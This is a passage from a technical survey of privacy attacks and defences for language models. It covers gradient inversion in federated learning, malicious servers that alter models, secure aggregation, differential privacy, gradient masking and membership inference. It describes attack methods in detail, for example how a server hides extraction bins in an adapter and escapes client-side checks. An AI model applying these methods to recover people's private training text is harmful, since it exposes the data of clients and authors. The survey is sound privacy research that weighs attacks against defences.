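The second gradient in the test is available only because of how certain models arrange their blocks. A block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward network, or MLP. In most designs, the MLP reads the result of the attention layer. In Pythia and GPT-J, the two work in parallel on the same input, so the first MLP processes each token before attention has mixed in any context. Its internal values for token v, written a_v, depend only on v, and the attacker can compute them. The gradient of the MLP's last matrix is then

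$$G_{\text{mlp}} = \sum_{v} d_v\, a_v^{\top}$$

where d_v is the sum of the block-output gradients at every occurrence of v. The attacker knows G_mlp and every a_v, and solves for d_v.

Suppose h is 2, the MLP has width 3, and three tokens have internal values (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The gradient has two rows and three columns, and each column is the d_v of one token. The attacker can read off all three, even though the gradient's rank is at most 2. The limit on the number of distinct tokens is now the width of the MLP, which is larger than h. Repeated tokens don't count towards this limit, but they make their contexts harder to separate.

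In one test on Pythia-160M, four clients together contributed 128 film-review texts of up to 16 tokens each, so the total number of tokens was 2.7 times the model's hidden dimension. The first pass recovered 51 texts exactly. Seven further passes each recovered more, bringing the total to 100 with no false recoveries. Without the comparison with output-layer rows, the attack recovered nothing. The headline result of 80.2% comes from averages with up to four times more tokens than the hidden dimension.

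Recovery depends mainly on the total number of sentences. With 512 texts of up to eight tokens, recovery was 43% when the researchers increased the number of clients and 41% when they increased the batch size. With 512 texts of up to 16 tokens (in total, nearly 11 times h), the attack found only 42 to 76 of them, depending on the dataset. The texts it recovered from company emails included a street address, phone numbers and a mention of a doctor's visit.

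The claim of 100% precision holds for short texts. On emails of up to 64 tokens, only 80% of the accepted sentences were genuine, and at 96 tokens only 67% were. The comparison with earlier attacks also disadvantages DAGER, which always misses the final token in this kind of training and so scores zero on exact recovery even if it recovers every other token.

The attack assumes that clients train the whole model and send raw gradients, that the server takes a plain or size-weighted average, and that the attacker knows the learning rate and the number of clients. The basic setting has one gradient step per round, but recovery was the same in 20 configurations with different numbers of local steps and learning rates. Recovery fell to zero with FedAdam, where the server rescales each entry of the average, leaving little more than its sign. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed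 for FedAdam might still succeed.

The attack is much weaker on models with the usual block design. For GPT-2, the researchers had to leave out the MLP test, and only 38 of the 57 sentences they accepted across 12 tests were exact. On Mistral-7B, they recovered seven of 32 short texts, even though the average covered only 256 tokens, far fewer than the hidden dimension of 4,096. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on averaging in Pythia-style models, but much weaker evidence against relying on it in other designs.

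A curious client can also try to recover other clients' personal details without gradients. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025) describes a text-only attack in which a client prompts the shared model with the opening words of texts in its own data and looks for those details in the replies.

### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning* (Zhang, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) describes the common version, in which each pair of clients agrees on a random mask that one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

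Suppose clients A, B and C have the values 5, 2 and 4. A and B share the mask 10, A and C share 3, and B and C share 6:

- A sends 5 + 10 + 3 = 18.
- B sends 2 − 10 + 6 = −2.
- C sends 4 − 3 − 6 = −5.

The server adds these to get 11, the true total, without learning any of the three values. If a client drops out, its masks no longer cancel, so clients also exchange shares of their secrets that let the others complete the calculation.

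Agreeing on new masks in every round takes a lot of communication. A protocol called MicroSecAgg reduces it by reusing masks, but Zhang and colleagues found that this is unsafe. If a client sends 5 plus a mask in one round and 8 plus the same mask in the next, an observer can subtract to learn that the client's value rose by 3. The researchers propose deriving a fresh mask for each round from a shared secret.

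Even a flawless secure aggregation protocol releases the sum of the clients' gradients. Hiding the individual gradients blocks attacks that need them, such as the one in *FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026). In principle, it does not block SOMP, which needs only an average, though the researchers tested SOMP on a single client's batch. It also does not stop the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, which starts from the models that the server sends to every client. Secure aggregation hides which client wrote a recovered sentence, unless the sentence itself identifies the client.

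An observer who obtains overlapping sums can learn more, because subtracting A + B from A + B + C leaves C. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026) presents an attack on secure aggregation in decentralised networks, where no central server collects the updates. Its examples include one short post recovered word for word and others recovered only in part.

### Servers that alter the model

All these attackers follow the training protocol. A malicious server can do more, because it chooses the parameters that clients train. *Decepticons* assumes that the client's software checks the model's architecture and follows the protocol, but accepts any parameters it receives. The server needs to send altered parameters only once, and the next normal update overwrites them.

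The method relies on the fact that if only one vector passes through a linear layer with a bias, dividing the gradient of one output's weights by the gradient of its bias gives back the vector. For example, gradients of (6, −2, 4) and 2 give (3, −1, 2). Many vectors would normally be mixed together, so the server sets the parameters to sort them into separate bins. It also changes the attention layer to add part of each sentence's first token to all the other tokens in that sentence, as a label that shows which tokens belong together.

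The attack recovered almost all the tokens in 32-token texts from more than 100 users and put over half of them in exactly the right position. On GPT-2, it correctly placed more than 90% of the tokens in single texts of over 1,000 tokens.

Later attacks target particular text or a particular client. *Panning for Gold in Federated Learning* (2023), which Wang and Li (2025) cite in *Hear No Evil*, extracts targeted text under aggregation of any size, according to its subtitle. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Leakage*, target one client. Their server hides the bins in an adapter, a small trainable module added to a frozen model. It sends the victim a working version and the other clients a version that hardly reacts to their data. The bins' part of the sum therefore comes almost entirely from the victim, even under secure aggregation. The attack works only if clients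 don't compare the models they receive.

In tests with ten clients holding 800 texts each, Shi and colleagues report recovering 59% to 79% of the victim's texts for all but one combination of model and dataset, for which they recovered 53%. Recovery was nearly exact with plain gradient descent. With AdamW, a more common training method, the recovered texts mostly kept their meaning but contained wording errors, such as "heed hers mother's advice" for "heeding her mother's advice". The server also needs public texts similar to the victim's to set up the bins.

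The adapter adds the same number to every entry of a hidden state. LayerNorm then removes that number, so the model's performance does not reveal the attack. Llama and Qwen2 use RMSNorm, which does not cancel the number exactly, so it has to be small on those models.

Clients can be malicious too. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), one of ten clients trained on texts designed to make the shared model reveal the other clients' secrets. That client extracted 83% to 100% of its 100 targets, depending on the model.

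### Checking the model before training

Wang and Li argue that malicious servers are not a serious threat in practice, because an attack that extracts a lot of data leaves visible traces. A client can look for attention weights set to zero or to the identity matrix, as in *Decepticons*, and standard software may reject or ignore layers that the client's model doesn't contain. Some attacks on image models avoid suspicious patterns by learning their parameters through ordinary training. Wang and Li reply that the leading attack of this kind depends on batch normalisation, which transformers don't use, and that several steps of local training would overwrite the attack's changes.

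They also built a detector that the client runs before regular training. The client takes five training steps on 128 of its own examples and scores how abruptly the weights, biases and some internal values change, which takes less than a second. In a normal model the highest score stayed below 4,000 throughout training, while under one attack the scores for some biases reached nearly 100 billion.

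These measurements come from ResNet-18, an image model. Wang and Li explain how their checks would extend to the attention layers of transformers, but they did not test the detector on a language model.

*Decepticons* had already acknowledged that a client could spot its duplicated weights, but said that an attacker could disguise them with a little noise. Clients who search for known patterns will always lag behind attackers, and the researchers trust differential privacy more. The published version of the adapter attack by Shi and colleagues has rows of identical weights and an unusual activation function, so a client who looked for either would catch it. Nobody has shown that the same checks would catch a version designed to evade them.

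*TriShield* (2026) proposes a defence for adapters in which the client uses 200 to 500 public texts to estimate which gradient directions its real task needs, and modifies its training accordingly. The defence doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

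## How well noise, masking and adapter training protect gradients

Clients can't foresee every attack, so ideally they would use a defence that works whatever the attacker does. Differential privacy offers this, but it lowers the model's accuracy, so many researchers try weaker noise or hide only part of the gradient.

### What differential privacy promises

Suppose a training procedure M runs on a dataset D, and D′ is the same dataset without one person's text. M is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outputs satisfy

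$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

and the same inequality with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for failure, often 10⁻⁵. With ε = 1, adding the text makes no output more than about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ.

The formula also limits reconstruction. An attacker who knows nothing about a random four-digit PIN has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. If the PIN occurs in one training text, ε = 1 keeps that chance below 3 in 10,000. With ε = 10, the multiplier is about 22,000, which puts the limit above 100%, so the formula no longer guarantees any protection.

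This guarantee holds against any attack, including one by someone who knows every other text in the dataset. It covers only one unit of data, which may be a single text or everything a client holds. If the unit is a text and a client repeats the same secret in 50 texts, the protection is much weaker. It also doesn't hide anything an attacker could learn without the client's data.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

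DP-SGD, the standard way to train a model with differential privacy, works as follows:

1. The client computes a separate gradient g_i for each of the B examples in a batch.
2. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, which is called clipping.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum, and divides by B:

$$\tilde{G} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

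4. An accounting method works out the total ε over all training steps.

With C = 1, clipping shortens the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, to (0.6, 0.8). It leaves (0.3, 0.4), whose length is 0.5, unchanged. Each example can then change the sum by a length of at most 1, so the client can calculate how much noise will hide any one example's contribution.

Without clipping, an unusual text could change the sum by any amount, and no fixed level of noise would be enough to hide it. Accounting is needed because an observer can average out noise over repeated releases. If a client sent the same gradient 100 times with fresh noise, averaging the copies would cut the noise to a tenth. Adding a little noise without clipping or accounting gives no meaningful guarantee, even if it stops a particular attack. The client must also add the noise before anyone else sees its gradient, since noise that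 the server adds later does not hide the gradient from the server.

Ren and Zhang (2026) explain why this noise harms training in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*. The true gradient shrinks as a model approaches its best parameters, but the noise doesn't, so the noise eventually dominates and the model stops improving before it reaches them. For a simple class of loss functions, their upper limit on the remaining loss grows with the square of both σ and C. They propose adding noise only at right angles to the gradient, which preserves the gradient's component in the direction that reduces the loss. They tested this on images, and their safety argument concerns inversion rather than a privacy budget.

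Feng and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy on BERT, which they trained to judge whether short sentences were grammatical. They clipped the gradients and calculated ε with δ = 10⁻⁵. On their accuracy scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Noise level | Accuracy measure | ε |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | No guarantee |
| 0.001 | 0.74 | 11 billion |
| 0.005 | 0.60 | 438 million |
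| 0.01 | 0.51 | 108 million |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 2.4 million |

Even the last of these privacy budgets, an ε of 2.4 million, guarantees no meaningful protection. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, so the chance of guessing one random token correctly is about e^(−10.3). The budget would therefore formally allow an attacker to recover a random text of more than 200,000 tokens. At that budget the model was nearly useless, yet GRAB, the attack by Feng and colleagues, still recovered some text.

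Larger batches make the trade-off less severe, because step 3 divides the noise by B. The trade-off is most severe for clients with only a few texts per update.

### Following a noisy gradient

Weak noise defeats DAGER completely, so it can look like a better defence than it is. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the true vector lay on the plane and the wrong one lay 1.15 away. Suppose noise tilts the plane so that the distances become 0.02 and 1.14. With its cutoff of 0.00001, DAGER would reject both vectors, although the true one is still easy to identify because it is much closer to the plane.

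*TIGER* describes an attack that looks for the smallest distance instead of applying a cutoff. The attacker puts a trial vector v in one position of the text, runs it through the first L layers of the model, and computes

$$\ell(v) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} d_l\!\left(\frac{z_l(v)}{\lVert z_l(v) \rVert}\right)^2$$

Here z_l(v) is the hidden state vector that enters layer l, and d_l is its distance from the span of that layer's query gradient. Dividing by the vector's length prevents the search from reducing the distance by shrinking it. The researchers used 15 layers, which lets the attacker combine weak evidence from each.

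The attacker adjusts v by gradient descent, taking 3,000 steps from each of 500 random starting points. These points resemble the embeddings that usually occur at that position in public text. The attacker keeps the best result and picks the token whose embedding is closest to it in direction.

In decoder models such as GPT-2 and Gemma 3, which use causal attention, the attacker recovers one token at a time. The opening tokens of all sentences in the batch are equally good solutions, so the search penalises directions that earlier sentences have already used. In a test with four sequences and light noise, removing this penalty lowered ROUGE-1 from 55 to 32.

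Encoder models such as BERT don't allow token-by-token recovery, so the attacker must adjust all positions at once. Keeping the recovered hidden states close to the gradient's span is not enough, because four copies of one sentence from a batch of four would fit it too. *TIGER* also requires that the hidden states together account for every direction in the gradient. Without this requirement, ROUGE-1 fell from 72 to 41, and none of ten attacks on batches of four recovered four different sequences.

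The table gives ROUGE-1 for Google's decoder model Gemma 3 4B, with Wikipedia passages cut to 16 tokens. DAGER scored zero at every nonzero noise level.

| Sequences in the batch | DAGER, no noise | TIGER, no noise | TIGER, noise 0.00001 | TIGER, noise 0.0001 | TIGER, noise 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 92.2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 90.6 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
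| 8 | 85.8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

The headline claim of more than 70% at a noise level of 0.001 is therefore true only for a single sequence. Splitting the text into more sequences lowers TIGER's score more than adding tokens does. With noise of 0.00005, TIGER scored 91 on one sequence of 128 tokens but 40 on eight sequences of 16 tokens each.

Without noise, TIGER scored 60 and LAMP scored 23 on batches of 16 with the encoder EmbeddingGemma. Noise of 0.00001 reduced TIGER's score to 22, slightly below LAMP's. Scores this low may reflect little more than words that occur in most passages.

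*TIGER* presents these results as the first successful reconstructions against defences based on differential privacy, but the researchers did not clip the gradients or calculate a privacy budget (ε). If a client had clipped to a length of 1 and added noise of 0.001, the standard formula for Gaussian noise would give an ε of about 500,000 for one update from a single example, and about 8,000 for a batch of eight. Lowering ε to 8 for a single example would take noise of about 0.6, 600 times as much. In a batch of 600, dividing by the batch size would reduce that noise to 0.001, but the tests at that noise level used at most eight sequences.

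It is unclear how much noise would defeat TIGER on single sequences, because the researchers tried nothing above 0.001. In their own accuracy test, Gemma's accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly dropped until the noise exceeded 0.01, and fell towards chance only at 1. This suggests that clients could add ten times the noise TIGER faced with little loss of accuracy, which might stop the attack but would not provide a formal guarantee.

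### Training only a small adapter

Clients often train only a small part of the model to save memory and communication. The most common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes a large matrix M and adds the product of two thin ones, so a layer with input X computes

$$Y = X(M + BA)$$

B reduces each input vector to r numbers, and A expands these back to the original width. The number r is called the rank, and *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gives a typical range of 1 to 64. If M has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16.8 million entries. At rank 4, A and B together have 32,768, or 0.2% as many.

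Let D be the gradient of the loss with respect to Y. The client then sends

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = X^{\top} D A^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = (XB)^{\top} D$$

The gradient of B has only r columns, each a weighted sum of all the input vectors. If a text has 16 tokens and r is 4, the attacker gets four weighted sums of 16 vectors, which are too few to find the span of those vectors. The gradient of A depends on the inputs only after B has reduced each one to r numbers. A usually starts at zero, so the gradient of B is zero in the first step.

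DAGER therefore works on LoRA only if the batch has no more tokens than the LoRA rank, a far stricter limit than the hidden dimension. In the comparison by Sami and colleagues, DAGER's performance dropped sharply once the rank was below the text length of 16 tokens. A low rank thus protects against this attack by a server that follows the training protocol, but it does not guarantee protection against others.

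In MineGrad, the attack by Sami and colleagues, a malicious server removes the obstacle by altering both the frozen model and the adapters. It gives each position in the text its own pair of coordinates and adds about 100 to one and −100 to the other. Ordinary embedding entries lie mostly between −1 and 1. The server also arranges the layers so that each token's weight in one column of B's gradient depends on the product of the token's values in one such pair. This product is about −10,000 for the token at the target position and close to zero for the others, so the column is almost a pure copy of that token's vector.

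Each adapter can reveal r tokens in this way. The server sets the layers to pass the vectors on unchanged, so adapters in different layers can reveal different tokens. At rank 4, four layers are enough for 16 tokens. In tests on five collections of text, MineGrad recovered 16-token texts almost perfectly from RoBERTa-base, an encoder similar to BERT. It recovered at least 97.8% of tokens with batches of eight texts, and between 42% and 52% with batches of 64.

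A low rank therefore does not protect clients who accept any model the server sends. The attack makes the model useless for its real task, which a client could notice. Sami and colleagues argue that training often runs unattended and that the server needs only one round. If the text belongs to the class that the altered model always predicts, the gradient is zero and the server must try another class.

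### Masking the gradients that attacks use

*AEGIS* (2026) proposes hiding parts of the gradient on purpose while leaving the rest of the model free to learn. It identifies three places where an attacker can read off tokens without searching: the attention gradients, the rows of the embedding table, and the first matrix of each MLP. The client then does the following:

- It freezes the attention layers, so they have no gradient.
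- It keeps 30% of the real embedding gradient and adds noise to every row, including the rows of absent tokens. In a model with 768 dimensions, the noise in a row is about 28 times as long as the average real row, so the part that remains is about 1% of the noise.
- It adds similar noise to the MLP gradients.

The client trains on the masked gradient too, and sends the same version to the server.

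Masking gradients in only one place does little because the attacker can use those from another. On GPT-2, the DAGER attack scored 100 without a defence, 51 with the attention layers frozen, and still 100 with noise added only to the embedding gradient. Combining the two defences reduced the score to 3. In *AEGIS*, full masking reduced nearly perfect scores to between 2 and 9 across 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters, which is too low for the attacker to recover a sentence. The paper's text gives the maximum as 0.5, but its own results contradict this.

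The defence had only small drawbacks. Perplexity fell from 26.0 to 25.6 on GPT-2 and from 25.7 to 22.1 on the larger GPT-2 XL, perhaps because freezing prevents overfitting, but it rose by about 8% on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Each training step took 10% to 22% longer.

The researchers also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and runs DAGER on the MLP gradients instead. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores out of 100.

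| Defence | GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 16.6 |
| Attention frozen, noise in the embeddings | 26.5 | 29.2 |
| The same, with noise in the MLP | 26.5 | 3.6 |

The MLP noise stopped this attacker on GPT-2 XL but made no difference on GPT-2. In these tests the client kept 30% of the real MLP gradient. When the researchers replaced all of it with noise, the score fell to 2 or 3 on both models, but an MLP matrix that receives only noise can't learn from the data. The almost unchanged perplexity they report for the comparison in the table comes from the 30% setting.

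GRAB remains a problem because it searches for a text that fits whatever gradient is left. With full masking on GPT-2, its score fell from 66 to 28 on film reviews but only from 53 to 46 on Wikipedia text, and it rose from 39 to 53 on dialogues. Each score is an average over only three to five sentences. *AEGIS* offers no privacy budget and tests only a single client and a single step. An attacker who combined many rounds might average out some of the noise.

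*AEGIS* also appears to contradict *TIGER* on how well DAGER survives noise. In *AEGIS*, DAGER scored 51 on Wikipedia text with noise of 0.001 on LLaMA-2 7B, while *TIGER* reports a score of zero on Gemma with a hundredth of that noise. The likely reason is that the version in *AEGIS* can fall back on the rows of the embedding gradient, which the attacker in *TIGER* does not receive. With attention frozen on GPT-2, the *AEGIS* version scored exactly the same as an attack that reads only those rows.

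### Disagreement over realistic settings

Some researchers doubt that gradient inversion threatens real deployments, and this question affects whether organisations use federated learning. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that an attacker might reconstruct patient information from the shared weights, and the project was not extended.

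Valadi and colleagues tested attacks on modern image classifiers and object detectors and found that reconstruction was improbable even for a single image if the server was honest. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that their limit on the reconstruction error grows with the square root of both batch size and image resolution. In their experiments on models trained with adapters, attackers recovered low-resolution images but not high-resolution ones.

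These results don't carry over directly to text. Both studies treat attacks that solve for the input in closed form as requiring a malicious server, whose changes a client could detect. This leaves gradient matching as the main threat from an honest server. But DAGER works on text without gradient matching or a malicious server. Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to other kinds of data.

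They also show that a failed attack doesn't prove the gradients are safe. For one small object detector, the quantity the attack minimises varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ along the path from a random start to the true image. The attack failed at ordinary 32-bit precision only because this variation was so small, so they had to use 64-bit numbers.

Feng and colleagues provide the main evidence on text under practical conditions. Their attack alternates between two searches. One adjusts the trial text, its labels and the estimated dropout pattern. The other rearranges the recovered tokens with a beam search and can insert padding tokens, so the attacker doesn't need to know each sentence's length.

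Five settings largely determine whether such attacks work:

- **Dropout.** On single sentences of five to nine words, with dropout on and the embeddings frozen, GRAB scored 88 on ROUGE-1 with its dropout estimate and 77 without it. Raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.4 made the model useless before it stopped the attack.
- **Batch size.** GRAB's score fell to 55 with 32 sentences and 40 with 128. ROUGE-2 fell from 64 to 14. An attacker would get many of the words in a large batch but few of the sentences, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that GRAB can't confirm which recovered text is genuine.
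- **Precision.** With 16-bit gradients and batches of four, DAGER scored zero on Gemma, but TIGER's score fell only from 99 to 95. Rounding therefore stops attacks with strict cutoffs, not gradient inversion in general.
- **Shared layers.** Freezing the embeddings removes the word list, and LoRA removes most of the span. Deleting small entries is less effective. GRAB still scored 86 after the client had set 99% of the gradient to zero, because the attacker could see which entries were missing and ignore them.
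- **Local steps.** Guo and colleagues found that several training steps before each update were enough to resist gradient matching on images. GRAB, TIGER and AEGIS were all tested with one step. DAGER, however, still recovered most of the text after ten passes over a small batch, so local steps are weaker protection for text than the image studies suggest.

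## Testing whether a text was in the training data

In membership inference, the attacker has a text and wants to know whether it was in a model's training data. The same test can help an author look for evidence of copying, or a researcher check whether exam questions leaked into the training data.

Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so a low loss is a hint of membership. For a text x of T tokens, the loss is the average of minus the logprobs:

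$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1})$$

The tester needs the log probabilities of the text's own tokens, which OpenAI's chat interface, for example, does not return. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) tries to estimate them for models that return only text.

A low loss is only weak evidence that a text was in the training data, because common or simple text also has a low loss. A model will give "Thank you for your email" a high probability whether or not it was trained on that sentence.

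### Correcting for easy text

Suppose someone wants to test the sentence "Maria keeps bees in Oslo", and each word is one token. The figures below are invented.

| Token | Logprob, tested model | Logprob, reference model | Expected logprob (μ) | Spread (σ) | Standardised logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | −5.0 | −5.2 | −7.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| keeps | −4.0 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| bees | −3.0 | −4.8 | −5.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
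| in | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Oslo | −2.5 | −4.1 | −4.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The loss is 15 / 5 = 3.0. If "Thank you for your email" has a loss of 1.1, a test based on loss alone would wrongly pick it as the sentence more likely to have been in the training data.

One correction is to subtract the loss under a reference model, ideally a similar model that never saw the text:

$$f_{\text{ref}}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x; M) - \mathcal{L}(x; M_{\text{ref}})$$

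The reference model's loss on the sentence about Maria is 3.8, so the score is −0.8. The polite sentence would have a loss of about 1.1 under both models and a score near zero. A suitable reference model is hard to find. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several public models and found that most worked poorly, partly because developers tend to collect the same web pages.

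Other corrections need only the tested model. The tester can divide the loss by the text's size after zlib compression, or subtract the average loss on slightly altered copies of the text.

Min-K% averages only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, on the theory that unseen text is more likely to contain a few very improbable words:

$$f_{\text{Min-}K}(x) = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \log p(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1})$$

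Here S is the set of selected tokens. With K = 40, S contains "Maria" and "keeps", and the score is 4.5. A lower score suggests that the text was in the training data.

But almost any word is improbable at the start of a sentence, so the low logprob of "Maria" may say little about membership. Min-K%++ therefore standardises each logprob:

$$z_t = \frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1}) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

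where μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the logprob if the model chose the token at random from its own predictions. "Maria" scores +1 because it is more probable than a typical choice at that position. The test then averages the lowest 40% of the standardised values, 0.0 and 0.5, to get 0.25. Here a higher score suggests membership.

### Comparing with many shadow models

A difference of −0.8 from one reference model is hard to interpret without knowing how much the loss varies between models. The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, measures this variation. The attacker trains many models, often called shadow models, on random samples of similar data. Some samples include the text and others don't. The attacker records the loss of each model on the text, fits one probability distribution to the losses of the models that saw it and another to the rest, and computes

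$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{IN}}(s)}{p_{\text{OUT}}(s)}$$

where s is the tested model's loss on the text.

Suppose the losses average 3.0 for shadow models that saw the sentence about Maria and 3.8 for those that didn't, and the losses in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. A loss of 3.0 is then e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely if the sentence was in the training data. If the standard deviation is 0.8, the ratio is only about 1.6.

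### When a score justifies an accusation

Researchers usually report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen member as more likely to be a member than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

AUC averages over all cutoffs, but someone who accuses a company of using a particular document must choose a single cutoff. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles, of which 100 were in the training data. A cutoff that catches half of those 100 and wrongly flags 10% of the others gives 50 correct accusations and 990 false ones. Researchers therefore also report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, meaning the share of training documents a test catches when it wrongly flags, say, 1% of other documents.

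The share of members among the tested texts also matters, since even a 1% false positive rate would produce 99 false positives here. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that, for models that generalise well, LiRA's precision fell from near-perfect to much lower once members were realistically rare and the attacker had to set the cutoff using shadow models. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank texts by risk rather than to identify a few members with certainty.

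### Benchmarks that a calendar can solve

Several tests published in 2023 and 2024 reached AUCs of around 0.8 on large pretrained models. Most of the studies collected their texts after the model's release. They took members from sources the developer had probably used, and non-members from texts published in the same sources after the training cutoff.

WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested whether the two groups could be separated without using a language model's outputs. At a 5% false positive rate, the best published attack identified 43.2% of members. Searching the text for dates identified 52.3%, and a simple classifier based on which words occur identified 94.7%.

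They beat the best reported attacks on all eight benchmarks they examined, including one of captioned images. On a set of scientific papers, they guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This rule caught 10.6% of members with no false positives, while the best reported attack caught 5.9% at a 1% false positive rate. Even a one-month gap was detectable, because papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a command in the LaTeX template of a conference whose submission deadline fell that month.

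Some of these wins were tiny, such as 79.9% against 79.6%. When a blind classifier succeeds, the benchmark can't show whether an attack detects membership or only dates and topics, though the attack may still detect some membership. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in six datasets that more than ten papers had used.

### What remains after a fair comparison

Duan and colleagues avoided the date problem by using the Pile, a public text collection split into training and held-out test parts. They ran five tests, including loss, Min-K% and a reference model, on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Among the collection's sources, only GitHub code gave an AUC above 0.6. On a mixture of the whole collection, the largest model's AUC was 0.513 for loss, 0.521 for Min-K% and 0.558 for the reference model.

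They suggest two main reasons. First, developers train models on an enormous amount of text, usually in only about one pass, so each text leaves little trace. Second, texts outside the training data share many phrases with texts in it. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in held-out medical papers, and 77% of those in held-out code, also occurred in the training data. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, since the tests worked best on code despite its high overlap.

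Removing the overlap leaves non-members that are less typical and therefore easier to tell from members. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap, the AUC of the loss test on the same model rose from 0.506 to 0.780 on medical papers and from 0.678 to 0.878 on code. They warn others not to build benchmarks this way.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates members from non-members more cleanly by using a Pythia model saved partway through training. Texts used in training before that point are members, and texts used after it are non-members. The developers had shuffled the training data, so the two groups should differ only by chance. Consistent with this, word-based classifiers told the groups apart about as well as chance, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51.

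None of the six attacks tested, including Min-K% and Min-K%++, had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The standard error was about 0.013, so a very small effect could have gone undetected. The six did not include attacks that compare the model with references.

It is also hard to define what counts as a member. Duan and colleagues replaced a few tokens of training texts with random ones, and the tests often classified the altered copies as non-members more confidently than real non-members, partly because a random word has a very high loss. But if a company's secret is "Product launch in Q2, 2025", a paraphrase in the training data reveals just as much as the original. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) also calls exact membership a blurred target.

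### LiRA on pretrained models

The poor results could mean that pretraining leaves little trace, or that tests that use little compute miss it. To find out, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models based on GPT-2. Most attacks used 128 of these models, and each text was in the training data of about half of them. Members and non-members were drawn at random from the same web collection, so the attacks could not tell them apart by date or topic.

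The table gives LiRA's AUC for models trained in a single pass, with 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA clearly beats guessing, so pretraining leaves a detectable trace. But no AUC reaches 0.7, even though the attackers in these experiments had far more knowledge and computing power than real ones would. More reference models would hardly help, since doubling the number trained on the text from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

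The irregular relation between model size and attack success is harder to explain. When Hayes and colleagues instead trained every model on the same amount of text, larger models were consistently easier to attack. Training details also matter. In two experiments that each trained a 140-million-parameter model for one pass over the data, the attack's AUC was 0.678 in one and 0.573 in the other, probably because of different learning rates and random variation.

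Random variation also makes decisions about individual texts less reliable. The researchers trained 127 copies of the 302-million-parameter model on the same 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that set the order of the texts. The AUC was close to 0.752 for every copy. But at a 2% false positive rate, the verdicts on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, with about half the copies giving each answer. Correctly identifying one of these texts as a member would therefore depend a lot on luck.

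### A coin-flip experiment on OLMo 2

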